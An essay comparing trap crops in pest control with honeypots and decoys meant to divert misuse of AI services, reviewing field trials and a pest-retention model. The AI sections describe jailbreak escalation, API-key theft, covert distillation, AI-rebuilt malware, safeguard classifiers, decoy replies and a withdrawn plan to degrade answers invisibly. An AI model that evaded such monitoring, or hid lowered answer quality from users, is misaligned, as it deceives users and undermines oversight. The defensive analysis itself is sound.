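# Trap crops and honeypots: do decoys that divert misuse of AI services still work at production volume?

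## What trap crops and AI honeypots have in common

Trap cropping is a method of pest control in which a farmer grows a patch of plants to draw insects away from the crop meant for sale. A honeypot is a similar decoy in computer security, a fake system that a defender sets up to occupy intruders and expose them. Companies that run AI services, and researchers who study attacks on those services, have begun to build such decoys against people who misuse AI models. Farmers have used decoys for longer, and although many trap crops work in small plots, few have reduced damage on commercial fields. Decoys against AI misuse have so far faced mostly small sets of test attacks, and it is an open question whether they would still work in production traffic, meaning the requests that real users send to a deployed service.

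Squash growers in New England can use a trap crop against their main pest, the striped cucumber beetle, which eats young plants and spreads bacterial wilt. Left alone, the beetles soon cover a field, and growers usually spray all of it. The alternative is to surround the summer squash or butternut with a ring of squash that the beetles like better, such as Blue Hubbard. UConn's guide for growers, *Perimeter Trap Cropping Works!*, compares the ring to fortress walls. Beetles flying in from any side meet the border first and stop there to feed, according to UMass' *Using perimeter trap crops to manage striped cucumber beetle bacterial wilt*, and the grower sprays only the border. A trap crop can be a different species, another variety, or the same crop at another growth stage, as long as the pests prefer it when they arrive.

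Entomologists have widened the definition of a trap crop over the years. Ben-Issa, Gomez and Gautier (2017), in *Companion Plants for Aphid Pest Management*, quote two versions. Hokkanen's, from 1991, covers plants that attract pests and either stop them from reaching the crop or gather them where the farmer can destroy them cheaply. Shelton and Badenes-Perez later added plants that divert, intercept or retain pests, and they included the diseases that insects carry. In both versions, the purpose is to protect the main crop. A trap crop, then, is a stand of plants grown to attract, intercept or hold pests so that the main crop suffers less damage. A border that attracts many beetles does not serve that purpose if the squash inside it suffers as much damage as it would have without the border.

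The security term is just as broad. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *honeypot* as a system, such as a web server, or a single resource, such as a file, that is designed to be attractive to intruders. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025). Part of their appeal is that attacks are hard to find among the mass of innocent activity in ordinary network logs, while a honeypot has no innocent activity to search through.

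*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) presents a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama does not require a password by default, and many owners leave their servers open to the internet, sometimes without meaning to. The honeypot is a fake server with no language model behind it, and it lists models that look ready for use. The more elaborate of its two versions answers common prompts from a prepared dictionary, does simple sums and repeats a phrase on request. Canned answers would arrive suspiciously fast, so the program adds delays based on timings of the real software, including one of more than 50 seconds when a visitor requests a model that would first have to load into memory. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact the server, so Elzer and colleagues regard any contact as suspicious.

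### Misuse of AI services and the usual response

The best-known form of misuse is the jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts meant to make a model produce content that its rules forbid. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, describe attackers who start with harmless questions about a related subject and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, adjusting each message to the model's last reply.

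Other attackers want to use the model at someone else's expense, not to get around its rules. They steal API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer's software to the service, or look for servers left open. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a supply chain in which criminals find exposed AI servers, check that they work and resell the access.

Bulk copying of outputs is a third problem, mostly for the provider. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This method, called distillation, is fine when the teacher's owner agrees. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes rival labs that did it covertly through networks of fake accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

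Another kind of misuse is help with hacking. The same report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware whenever they did. In another case, criminals stole an AI API key from one victim's software vendor and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so one case can fall into two categories. The people involved range from state-sponsored groups and spyware vendors to fraudsters and lone activists. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they show the range of misuse better than they show a typical case.

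Providers use several layers of defence against misuse. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes its own. It trains the model to decline harmful requests, and separate models called classifiers monitor conversations for particular kinds of violation as they happen. When a classifier flags something, the service can steer the reply with added instructions or stop it altogether, and staff can warn the account's owner or close the account. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that check both what users send and what the model writes against written rules. These rules allow, for instance, help with chemistry homework but not with making "Schedule 1" chemicals, a class that includes chemical-warfare agents. The company concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

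Most of these measures are visible to the user. An attacker who is refused or banned learns that the service has noticed, and often roughly what it prohibits, which helps in planning a second attempt. A decoy hides this information, which distinguishes it from other kinds of diversion. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI began sending traffic that looked like hacking to a less capable model, but OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* promises to notify users when this happens. An attacker who reads the notice knows about the switch, so the weaker model is a fallback rather than a decoy.

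### Where a decoy can stand

A decoy can be part of the conversation itself. A decoy reply is an answer or question from a chat service that seems useful to an attacker but contains no usable harmful content. In the design by Wu and colleagues, a filter rewrites the main model's answer to remove any workable instructions, and a second, smaller model adds a bait question on the same subject. Someone who asks about the history of phishing emails might get a short history, followed by a question about whether the wording or the delivery interests them more. A student would take the question as an ordinary clarification, but the designers hope an attacker will take it as a sign of progress and become more explicit. Another model then judges from the next messages whether the intent is harmful. The weakness of this approach is that honest users can get decoy replies too, and the designers' first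 test set contained no harmless requests.

Anthropic came close to putting something like this into production in June 2026. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, was to give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, and the model's documentation stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers objected that hidden degradation would spoil honest benchmarking and make every answer harder to trust, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported. Anthropic gave way the day after the announcement and switched to an open downgrade to an older model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier edition had described the initial version of the safeguards. The stated aim of the original plan was to make answers less useful, not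 to lure anyone into revealing more, as a honeypot would. But like a honeypot, it would have presented worse answers as normal ones, and honest users minded that.

Defenders can also hide decoys among real resources. A planted token is a fake credential, file or tool that no honest user has a reason to touch, so any use of it raises an alert. *Optional Traps* (2026) cites an older version, the honeyword, as a forerunner of its own fake credentials. Honeywords are false passwords stored beside the real ones, and a thief who cracks the stolen file and tries one reveals the theft. Defenders can plant fake API keys in the same way. One criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for keys and other secrets that developers had left inside. A fake key in one of those apps would have been collected with the real ones, and the first attempt to use it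 would have raised an alert. Honest users hardly ever encounter such tokens, but an attacker who never looks for credentials won't encounter them either.

The remaining position for a decoy is beside the service. A fake endpoint is a server that imitates a real AI service and is deliberately left open to abuse, like the Ollama imitation described above. It can catch people who scan the internet for open servers, but not someone who pays for an account and types jailbreaks into the real chat window.

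Some designs combine positions. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence against AI agents that break into web applications. Before deployment, a model reads the application's source code and plans suitable decoys. Once a visitor's behaviour confirms an attack, a router sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where even a working exploit does not damage the original.

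### Attracting, detecting and reducing harm

People who recommend decoys tend not to distinguish between attracting attackers, detecting them, and reducing harm to real users and victims. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a decoy can have one without the others.

Attraction is how much more likely a pest or attacker is to choose the decoy than a single equivalent real target. Counting visits to a fake endpoint does not show attraction, because a scanner that tries every address on the internet will visit both the decoy and the real server. For the same reason, an entomologist testing whether beetles prefer Blue Hubbard squash has to offer them summer squash as well.

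Detection requires only that attackers touch the decoy and that honest users do not. It can come too late to prevent the attack, as when a honeyword raises the alarm after the password file has been stolen. A decoy can also be useful without detecting anything. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind automated attacks, cites two systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, that try to keep an attacking agent busy with fakes and away from the real target without identifying the model that drives it. Anthropic also appears to have built a decoy that raises no alarm. When the source code of its programming tool Claude Code leaked, the blogger alex000kim (2026), in *Claude Code source leak*, found a setting that adds definitions of fake tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who recorded the traffic to train a rival model would copy the fakes too, which would make the training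 data worse.

Reduced harm is the hardest claim to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the decoy. Two recent papers on AI attackers show how to make that comparison. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* argues that if deception only made attacks harder, fewer would succeed anywhere, but if it diverted the attacker, attacks would still succeed against the copy while the original stayed intact. *Optional Traps* points out that defenders often repair real weaknesses when they install decoys, so any reduction in harm may come from the repairs. The fair control is a system with the same repairs and no decoys, which the paper notes few studies have used.

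The word "harm" is also ambiguous, because a decoy that keeps attackers "away from real users" may protect different things. It may keep attackers off the real model, which saves the provider computing time and denies attackers the model's abilities. It may keep them out of customers' accounts and data, which is what a planted credential is suited to do. Or it may protect the people the misuse would ultimately hurt, who are often not customers. For example, Anthropic's report describes a customer that was itself the perpetrator, a studio that used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps. The personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

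A decoy can divert a fraudster without protecting the fraudster's targets. A fraudster who wastes an afternoon on a decoy reply goes without the model's real help for that time, but the targets benefit only if no other model will do the job. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse its models may use several AI models at different stages of one operation.

### From a small test to a whole service

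Suppose that a test finds a decoy effective: of the attacks that meet it, a share *e* end there and do no harm. To know what the decoy would do for a whole service, one needs two more quantities. The first is its reach, *r*, the share of all misuse attempts that ever meet a decoy. The other is displacement, *d*, the share of the stopped attempts that turn up again on another account, service or model. If nothing else changes, the decoy removes roughly this share of all misuse:

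*r* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

In an invented example, a decoy stops nine in ten of the attacks that reach it (*e* = 0.9), one attack in five reaches it (*r* = 0.2), and half of the attackers it stops go elsewhere (*d* = 0.5). The decoy then removes 9 per cent of the misuse. A laboratory test measures *e* and usually fixes *r* and *d* at the values most favourable to the decoy. The experimenter sends every attack to the decoy, so *r* is 1, and a scripted attacker has nowhere else to go, so *d* is 0.

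The value of *e* may also change, because it depends on how strongly the decoy attracts attackers and how long they stay, and both may fall once attackers learn to recognise it. A test set containing only attacks also cannot produce false alarms, while a deployed service handles many honest requests for every harmful one. A few hundred test conversations can therefore give a sound estimate of *e* for those attacks but leave the effect on the service almost unknown.

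Trap crops face a similar difficulty as fields grow, because a border of fixed width takes up a smaller share of the land. A two-metre border takes up 36 per cent of a square plot 20 metres across, but only 4 per cent of one 200 metres across, where it has about 150 times as much main crop to protect. But UConn warns that for some pests a garden-sized plot is too small and the method needs larger plantings.

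How much this matters depends on the decoy's purpose. A provider can learn that credentials were stolen when one thief tries a planted key, even if most misuse never involves that key. But a decoy meant to reduce the number of people harmed by misuse needs all three quantities to remain adequate at full volume.

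## How trap crops performed in small plots and on commercial fields

### Ten successes in nearly 100 systems

In 2006, Anthony Shelton and Francisco Badenes-Perez, the entomologists who widened the definition of a trap crop, reviewed nearly 100 combinations of pest, trap crop and main crop. Holden, Ellner and colleagues point out in *Designing an effective trap cropping strategy* (2012) that only ten of these succeeded on a commercially viable scale.

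Decades of research had therefore given farmers few methods they could use. But the failure rate in commercial trials was not necessarily 90 per cent, because researchers never took many of the other systems to a commercial field. According to Holden and colleagues, most trap-crop research consists of small, short experiments on how attractive a candidate plant is. The ten successes exclude systems that got no further than such experiments, as well as those that failed on farms. If researchers had tried 30 of the systems at commercial scale, for example, the success rate there would have been one in three.

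Farmers may also reject a trap crop that works. In *Living on the Edge*, George, Port and Collier (2019) suggest that uptake is low because trap crops take up land and farmers have to establish and manage a second crop in the same field. They found few new commercial examples after 2006 and argue that trap crops suit small growers better, especially those who would accept a smaller harvest in return for using less pesticide.

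A more recent review, *Host Plant Apparency and Push–Pull Strategies* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the size of the planting matters too. Shao and colleagues report that successful systems have typically covered less than 30 by 30 metres, with the trap crop planted all the way round. No plant in such a plot is more than 15 metres from the border. They add that it is still unclear whether these borders attract pests out of the plot or only intercept pests that fly in from outside.

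Whether a border crop intercepts pests or attracts them affects how well it can be expected to work in a larger field. A border that intercepts pests could protect a field of any width, as long as the pests arrive from the edges and stay where they land. One that attracts pests has to draw them from the middle of the field, which may be 100 metres away. UConn advises that trap cropping works best against insects of intermediate mobility. Air currents carry aphids into all parts of a field, and some strong fliers come down from a height, so neither has to cross the border first.

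### Pests on the trap crop, damage on the main crop

Reported success with trap crops varies by pest. Hokkanen (2003), in *Focusing on the insect*, examined about 200 papers published since 1990, covering more than 60 insect species. The diamondback moth, whose larvae eat cabbage and its relatives, had the highest proportion of papers claiming at least some success. Lygus bugs came next, followed by stink bugs and flea beetles, while aphids had the lowest. Yet in some trials on diamondback moths, stink bugs and flea beetles, the trap crop attracted the pest but gave the main crop little or no protection.

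The widest of these trials tested a trap crop against stink bugs, which feed on fruit and spoil it. In *Evaluating a polyculture trap crop for organic management of Halyomorpha halys* (2017), Mathews, Blaauw and colleagues planted sunflower and sorghum to protect organic peppers at 11 sites in eight US states. Over two seasons, they counted the bugs weekly from mid-June through September and compared the fruit with peppers that had no trap crop. The trap crop held 5 to 50 times as many stink bugs per square metre as the peppers and stayed attractive for eight weeks. Late in the season, the protected peppers also had fewer bugs than the unprotected ones. But damage to the fruit fell by only about 2 per cent, too little to justify the cost. Mathews and colleagues suggest adding other controls earlier in the season to target the first adults to arrive.

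To improve on this, other trials added traps baited with pheromones, the insects' own scent signals, to the trap crop. In a 2012 trial reported by SARE, a US programme that funds sustainable farming research, a sunflower border with such traps held more than twice as many stink bugs as the vegetables inside it. The bugs reached the vegetables later than usual, but the drop in numbers on the tomatoes and peppers came only after mid-August. *Influence of Pheromone-Baited Traps on Stink Bugs in Cotton* describes an earlier experiment with soybean as the trap crop for cotton. The traps caught many bugs but did not significantly reduce the number in the cotton. The traps stood less than two metres from the cotton and may have drawn bugs onto the nearest rows.

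Reviewers do not always separate the number of insects on a crop from the amount of damaged fruit. Sarkar, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Trap Cropping as Companion Plants*, cite stink bugs as a pest that trap crops manage effectively in both organic and conventional farming. The pepper trial supports this for insect numbers, but hardly at all for fruit damage.

*Diamondback moth in crucifers* (Badenes-Perez, Shelton and Nault, 2003) describes the record of trap crops against the diamondback moth as "a history of successes and failures". Yellow rocket, a wild relative of mustard, looks close to ideal as a trap crop for this moth because females prefer to lay their eggs on it and the larvae cannot survive there. *Using Yellow Rocket as a Trap Crop for Diamondback Moth* (Badenes-Perez, Shelton and Nault, 2005) reports that, in field plots in 2003, cabbage grown alone had 5.2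 to 11.3 times as many larvae as cabbage grown with several rows of yellow rocket.

By contrast, trap crops did not protect broccoli in a later trial in Yuma, Arizona. Researchers planted yellow rocket and Indian mustard with the broccoli, in layouts that commercial growers could use, and applied no insecticide. *Evaluation of Trap Cropping for Control of Diamondback Moth* (2020) reports that the moths strongly preferred both trap crops for laying eggs, and that few larvae survived on either. But in both the autumn and spring seasons, the broccoli had about as many insects with a trap crop as without one, and the share of infested heads at harvest did not differ significantly. The main crop, place and layout all differed from those in the cabbage experiment, so the comparison does not prove that a more commercial layout caused the failure. The trial does show that a plant can attract a pest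 and kill its young without protecting the crop beside it.

The flea beetle trials by George and colleagues show in more detail how this can happen. Flea beetles chew small holes in the leaves of cauliflower and similar crops. The researchers built mesh cages 60 centimetres wide, open at one end so that beetles could enter from the surrounding field, and put six potted cauliflowers in each. In front of these they placed six turnip rape plants, six more cauliflowers or nothing. They set up ten cages with each arrangement and counted the feeding holes after a week.

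In the cages with a turnip rape border, the beetles made 96 per cent of their holes in the border. The cauliflowers behind it had about 40 per cent fewer holes than those with no border, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.097). An average cage had 103 holes without a border and 1,558 with a turnip rape border. The border took about 1,500 holes but spared the cauliflowers only about 40, so most of the feeding on it was not diverted from the cauliflowers. Judging the protection by the 96 per cent alone would greatly overestimate it.

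In a second cage experiment, George and colleagues left 0, 3 or 6 metres of bare soil between the turnip rape and the cauliflowers. The cauliflowers' share of the holes fell from nearly 6 per cent with no gap to just over 1 per cent with the widest. A gap may keep beetles on the trap crop from moving to the main crop. But a wider gap also put the cauliflowers further from the open end of the cage, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects because it had no cages with cauliflowers at the same distances but without a trap crop. George and colleagues doubt that commercial growers would leave so much land bare.

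They also ran an outdoor trial for most of the growing season. Each plot was a square of 49 plants, 1.75 metres on a side, and there were three plots of each kind. For the first month the turnip rape border made no significant difference to the cauliflowers inside it, although after 29 days the plots with a border had about seven times as many holes in total. By day 49, when damage was heavier, the cauliflowers inside the border had significantly fewer holes. However, the border occupied 24 of the 49 places, so a grower would have to give up about half the main crop to protect the rest. Commercial trap crops normally take about 10 per cent of the field.

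Other work on flea beetles is no clearer. Shao and colleagues describe a radish trial that used winter rape as the trap crop and tomato plants meant to repel the beetles. The combination failed even with an added chemical attractant, partly because the rape was not attractive enough. Reviewers also disagree about Chinese cabbage as a trap crop for white cabbage. George and colleagues cite it as a failure against flea beetles when the two are interplanted, whereas Sarkar and colleagues list the same pair among combinations that reduced pest numbers.

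### Successes on working farms

Holden and colleagues found that in at least nine of the ten commercial successes from the 2006 review, growers planted an attractive trap crop and also kept pests from leaving it. The most common method, used in four of the ten, was to spray the trap crop with insecticide. Holden and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why keeping pests in the trap crop might matter so much.

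They found five more successes from the years after the review. In three of them, growers sprayed the trap crop. In the fourth, they regularly vacuumed lygus bugs off strips of alfalfa that protected organic strawberries. In the fifth, rows of sunflowers around soybeans protected them from a stem-boring beetle. The sunflowers covered more than 20 per cent of the land, at least twice the usual share for a trap crop. *Potential of Trap Crops for Integrated Management of the Tropical Armyworm* reports that the female beetles gathered and stayed on the sunflowers, which greatly reduced infestation of the soybeans.

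Some of the best evidence from working farms comes from Florida, where researchers surrounded nine commercial cabbage fields with two rows of collards, a leafy relative of cabbage that diamondback moths prefer. According to UConn, moth numbers in the cabbage stayed below the level at which growers normally spray in all nine fields, but reached it in 60 per cent of nearby fields without collards. Moth numbers on the collards passed that level at eight of the nine fields. A parasitic wasp already living in the area helped keep the moths from spreading to the cabbage. The farmers saved $117 to $156 per hectare on chemicals and sprayed 56 per cent less often, although they still had to treat the cabbage for other caterpillars.

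The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *A Salad That Diamondback Moths Can't Resist* (1999) reports a larger reduction in spraying, 75 to 100 per cent, in farm experiments with collards in north-east Florida. That figure covers only sprays against the diamondback moth, so it does not contradict the smaller figure. These results are more persuasive than a count of moths on collards because they compare whole fields and measure spraying, which growers pay for. But the wasp contributed to the result, and a farm where it is scarce might not do as well.

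In Connecticut, researchers planted hot cherry peppers around bell peppers to protect them from the pepper maggot, a fly larva that lives inside the fruit. They tested this border, insecticide sprayed along the field edge, and the two together. At harvest, at least 98 per cent of the bell peppers inside a trap crop were free of pests, while 15 per cent of those in plots of bell peppers alone were infested. UConn reports that commercial farmers who adopted the method harvested 99.99 per cent clean fruit and did better than farms that relied on well-timed sprays over the whole field. The farmers who adopted it cut insecticide use on peppers by up to 89 per cent, and their profits rose by $13 to $378 per hectare.

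The Blue Hubbard border also did well on farms. In UConn's account of the Connecticut experiments, more than 94 per cent of the cucumber beetles were on the border plants, and beetle numbers on the unsprayed summer squash fell by up to 95 per cent. Spraying the border also cut squash vine borer infestation by 88 per cent. Six commercial growers used the method in 2002, and all said they had better pest control and would continue.

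The farm results for peppers and squash are weaker evidence than the experiments. Farmers who agree to try a new method may differ from their neighbours in other ways, and their impression that pest control has improved doesn't come from a controlled comparison. UConn also promotes the method it describes. Even so, the farmers were growing crops for sale, and their clean harvests and lower spraying costs are hard to dismiss.

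Majumdar and Price (2019) argue in *Major Lessons From Large-Scale Trap Cropping Demonstrations for Pest Reduction in Vegetables* that alternative methods of pest control have to work both in small plots and at the scale of a farm. Researchers in Alabama tested trap crops on larger areas, including some plots of about two acres. They planted two rows each of sunflower and sorghum two weeks before transplanting tomatoes beside them. Majumdar, Balusu and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovations in Large-Scale Trap Cropping for Reducing Insect Pests* that in years with normal rainfall, these tomatoes had 78 to 90 per cent fewer leaffooted bugs, which suck sap from the fruit, than tomatoes without a trap crop.

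Drought made the bugs feed more heavily. In such conditions, Majumdar and colleagues recommend extra rows of trap crop, planted at different times so that the bugs always have something to eat, and report a reduction of over 60 per cent. They also advise spraying the young bugs on the sorghum with organic insecticides. The trap crops saved nearly three insecticide treatments on the main crop. However, the percentages refer to insects on the tomatoes, and the reduction in damaged fruit can be much smaller, as the pepper trial showed.

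In the Alabama work on squash, Hubbard squash attracted nearly 20 times as many cucumber beetles as the main crop during a heavy migration. A mixture of trap crops cut adult squash bugs on nearby yellow squash by 70 per cent and their eggs by 95 per cent. But the Hubbard squash was less effective when it stood 150 to 200 feet (about 45 to 60 metres) from the main crop, a distance that a plot 30 metres across is too small to test. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that large areas may need several plantings of mixed trap crops. These plantings take more land and labour.

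The largest use of trap crops is in German sugar beet farming. Sarkar and colleagues report that farmers there plant them before the beet on more than 40 per cent of the land used for that crop, mainly to reduce nematodes, which are tiny worms in the soil. Distance is not a problem because the two crops grow on the same land at different times, so the pest never has a choice between them. The method succeeds at commercial scale, but it provides little evidence about whether a border of trap crops can protect a large field from flying insects.

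### Push-pull in East Africa

Push-pull adds a second plant that repels the pest. In the best-known version, East African farmers grow *Desmodium*, a low plant, between their rows of maize and Napier grass around the field. The smell of *Desmodium* deters stemborers, which are moths whose larvae tunnel into maize stalks. The grass attracts egg-laying females, but their larvae do badly on it. *The Use of Push-Pull Strategies in Integrated Pest Management* (Cook, Khan and Pickett, 2007) is one of the main accounts of the strategy. Khan also led work on the system in Kenya.

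Push-pull has documented successes on small cereal farms in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. Besides controlling insects, it suppresses striga, a weed that attacks maize. George and colleagues note that farmers often harvest the trap crop as fodder, so the land under it is not wasted. These benefits make the system worth adopting even where the reduction in stemborers alone would not cover the cost of the trap crop border.

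Few other push-pull systems have done as well. Eigenbrode, Birch and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *A mechanistic framework to improve understanding and applications of push-pull systems* that the idea is decades old but has few successful applications. A version for vegetables controls leafminers, whiteflies and fruit flies on tomatoes and kale, but not thrips or bollworms on the tomatoes, or cabbage loopers on the kale. In Ethiopian trials, the maize system reduced stemborers only in landscapes of intermediate complexity. It had no effect where maize dominated the land or where there was a lot of perennial vegetation. Shao and colleagues, who review both cases, say that the African results have transferred poorly to intensive farming.

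It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the trap crop. Shao and colleagues argue that in some settings the repellent plants may provide most of it by making the maize harder to find. The East African farms are therefore good evidence that the combination works in small fields, but weaker evidence that Napier grass alone would protect the maize. They also show that a method can spread to many farms without having to work in one very large field.

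### Why small plots can mislead

Experimenters usually put treated and untreated plots close together so that both have the same soil and weather, but insects can then move between them. *Like moths to a street lamp*, a paper on field experiments about environmental change, warns that animals may crowd into the plots they prefer at artificially high densities, and this concern also applies to trap crops. Beetles that leave a trap crop may settle in the untreated plot next door, which makes the trap crop look more protective than it is. Or the trap crop may draw beetles out of the untreated plot, which hides some of the trap crop's benefit. Split tests of online services can go wrong in the same way. When a trap crop surrounds a whole commercial field, there is no untreated plot nearby, and beetles that leave the border are more likely to land on the main crop.

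Another weakness of choice tests is that they put both plants within easy reach of the insect. In a large field, an insect that has got past the border is surrounded by the main crop and may never come near a trap plant. The test can therefore correctly show which plant the insect prefers but still be a poor guide to where it will feed.

Short trials can miss what happens when the trap crop runs out. The Alabama researchers planted turnips around cabbage to catch the yellowmargined leaf beetle. The beetles stayed off the cabbage as long as there were turnips when the first generation arrived. But the larvae can destroy the turnips, and later generations may then move quickly onto the cabbage, where organic insecticides hardly control them. A one- or two-week trial, like the cage experiments with turnip rape, could have ended before the turnips were gone.

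Low pest numbers can make a trap crop look either less or more effective than it is. In the open-field trial of turnip rape, damage was so light at first that a real benefit did not show up until later. A border that works against a few beetles may be overwhelmed in a year with many, and the smaller reduction that the Alabama researchers reported under drought is consistent with this.

Experiments that varied plot size confirm that it can change the result. Duffield and Aebischer (1994), in *The effect of spatial scale of treatment with dimethoate*, sprayed an insecticide on plots of winter wheat in southern England that ranged from 4 by 4 metres to 288 by 288 metres. They then trapped insects and other invertebrates at the centre of each plot to track their return, and found that recovery depended on plot size. Animals from unsprayed wheat had to travel at least 2 metres to reach the centre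 of the smallest plot and 144 metres to reach the centre of the largest. The experiment shows that movement from the surroundings can easily alter what a researcher measures in a small plot, although it did not involve trap crops.

The effect of scale also depends on the pest. Banks varied the mixture of plants and the size of the patches in *The scale of landscape fragmentation affects herbivore response to vegetation heterogeneity*. Flea beetles responded very differently at different scales. Cabbage aphids responded to the mixture at every scale tested, and cabbage butterflies responded to neither the mixture nor the scale. The results of a small trial could therefore hold on a larger field for one pest but not for another on the same farm.

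Shao and colleagues propose an experiment that would address several of these problems. It would use large, matched plots of the same main crop, some with a trap crop around the whole edge, some with trap plants only in the interior, and some with none. Interior trap plants cannot intercept pests on their way in, so any protection they gave would have to come from attraction. Shao and colleagues also suggest marking and releasing insects to see whether they land first on the border or reach it only after being in the main crop.

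## Why attracting pests is not enough

In several of the field trials, the trap crop was full of insects but the main crop was hardly better off, perhaps because the insects did not stay. Most plants in a commercial field belong to the main crop, so a beetle that leaves the trap crop will probably land on one of them. Trials rarely show this, because researchers usually count the insects on each crop at intervals, and a count mixes arrivals with departures. Following individual insects would separate the two, but Holden and colleagues describe this as slow and often infeasible, and used a mathematical model instead.

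### How the model works

In each time step of the model, an insect leaves its plant with probability *dC* if it is on the main crop and *dT* if it is on the trap crop. Retention on the trap crop is 1 − *dT*, the chance that an insect is still on its trap plant one step later. If *dT* is 0.1, retention is 0.9 and the average stay is ten steps.

An insect that leaves its plant then settles on another within reach. It is *a* times as likely to choose a given trap plant as a given main-crop plant. If *a* is 2 and nine insects leave a plant that has one trap plant and seven main-crop plants as neighbours, on average two will settle on the trap plant and one on each main-crop plant.

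The mathematics is simplest if every insect can reach every plant in the field at each step. Let *n* be the number of trap plants per main-crop plant. If the trap crop takes 10 per cent of the land, *n* is 1/9. A departing insect then settles on the trap crop with probability *an* / (1 + *an*) and on the main crop with probability 1 / (1 + *an*), wherever it started.

After enough steps, as many insects move one way as the other. If *P* is the share of pests on the main crop, the flow from the main crop to the trap crop is *P* × *dC* × *an* / (1 + *an*). The flow back is (1 − *P*) × *dT* / (1 + *an*). Setting the two equal and solving for *P* gives the long-run share of pests on the main crop:

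*P* = *dT* / (*dT* + *an* × *dC*)

This is the well-mixed case of the equation that Holden and colleagues use. Their full version uses the average numbers of trap plants and main-crop plants near an insect, and those averages can differ between insects on the two crops.

Suppose that half the pests on the main crop leave at each step (*dC* = 0.5) and that *an* is 0.5, as it would be if a trap plant 4.5 times as attractive as the main crop covered 10 per cent of the land.

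| Retention on the trap crop | Average stay on a trap plant | Share of pests on the main crop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 steps | 67% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 steps | 62% |
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 29% |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 7% |

Raising a trap crop's retention from 0.5 to 0.6 hardly helps, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.98, a slightly smaller increase, removes three-quarters of the pests still on the main crop. The benefit depends on how often pests leave the trap crop. The first increase cuts departures by a fifth, while the second cuts them by four-fifths.

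A small test can easily miss the difference between retention rates of 0.90 and 0.98 per step. If a researcher put 50 insects on trap plants and checked them one step later, about five would have left at 0.90 and about one at 0.98, and chance could produce a gap of that size. The same would be true of 50 attackers on a decoy.

The formula also depends on how readily pests leave the main crop. If *dC* in the worked example were 0.05 instead of 0.5, 80 per cent of the pests would be on the main crop at a retention of 0.9. *Bugs scaring bugs* describes an experiment in which whiteflies preferred cucumber, the trap crop, to poinsettia, but tended to stay on poinsettia once they had settled there. The experimenters tried to drive them out by releasing natural enemies among the poinsettias, but only one of the three species they tested increased movement to the cucumber.

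### When trap plants are far apart

Insects in a real field cannot reach every plant at once, so Holden and colleagues also simulated a field as a grid. One grid had 30 by 30 plants, including nine evenly spaced trap plants (1 per cent). Another had 28 by 28 plants, including 16 trap plants (2 per cent). Each run began with ten insects on every main-crop plant and lasted 100 steps. Some insects could move only to the next plant, while others could move up to five plants away.

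When retention was 0.9, more than 25 per cent of the insects stayed on the main crop, however attractive the trap plants were. Doubling the number of trap plants helped with insects that moved one plant at a time, but a quarter of them still stayed on the main crop. When retention was 0.98, the share on the main crop fell to as little as 1 per cent.

The well-mixed formula has no such floor, because a sufficiently attractive trap crop would empty the main crop at almost any retention. The floor appears in the simulation because the trap plants are isolated. An insect that leaves one can reach only main crop plants and has to land there, however attractive the trap plants are.

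Even if every such insect returned to a trap plant on its next move, it would spend an average of two steps on the main crop for every ten on the trap crop, which would keep 17 per cent of the insects on the main crop. The simulated share is higher, presumably because many insects needed several moves to come within reach of a trap plant. At a retention of 0.98, the same rough calculation gives 4 per cent, which is more than the simulation's lowest figure. The calculation is better at explaining why some insects always remain on the main crop than at predicting how many.

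High retention does not help if pests never reach the trap crop. When trap plants made up 1 per cent of the field and insects moved one plant at a time, the trap crop gave no meaningful protection even with retention close to 100 per cent. Planting all the trap plants in one clump usually made matters worse, since much of the field then had none nearby. A clump does hold insects better, because an insect that leaves one trap plant is likely to land on another. But this advantage appeared only after more than 1,000 moves per insect, which Holden and colleagues consider unrealistic for a farm.

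In the simulation, rows of trap plants did about as well as evenly scattered ones, except against the insects with the shortest reach. This is encouraging because rows are the easiest layout for farmers to plant. But the field was only 72 plants long and had two rows running across it, so the result does not show that a border can protect the middle of a field hundreds of metres wide.

### How attractive a trap plant has to be

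Holden and colleagues consider a trap crop effective if no more than 20 per cent of the pests remain on the main crop. Their rule of thumb is that retention of 85 to 90 per cent can achieve this if *an* is greater than 2. A trap plant would therefore have to be nearly 20 times as attractive as a main-crop plant if the trap crop covered 10 per cent of the land, and 38 times as attractive if it covered 5 per cent. With a less attractive plant, only retention very close to 100 per cent is enough.

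A similar calculation helps interpret the counts from field trials. Suppose a trap crop covers a tenth of the land. If it holds 20 times as many insects per plant as the main crop, 31 per cent of the insects are still on the main crop. If it holds five times as many, 64 per cent are. The pepper trial's range of 5 to 50 times could therefore mean anything from slight to substantial relief for the peppers.

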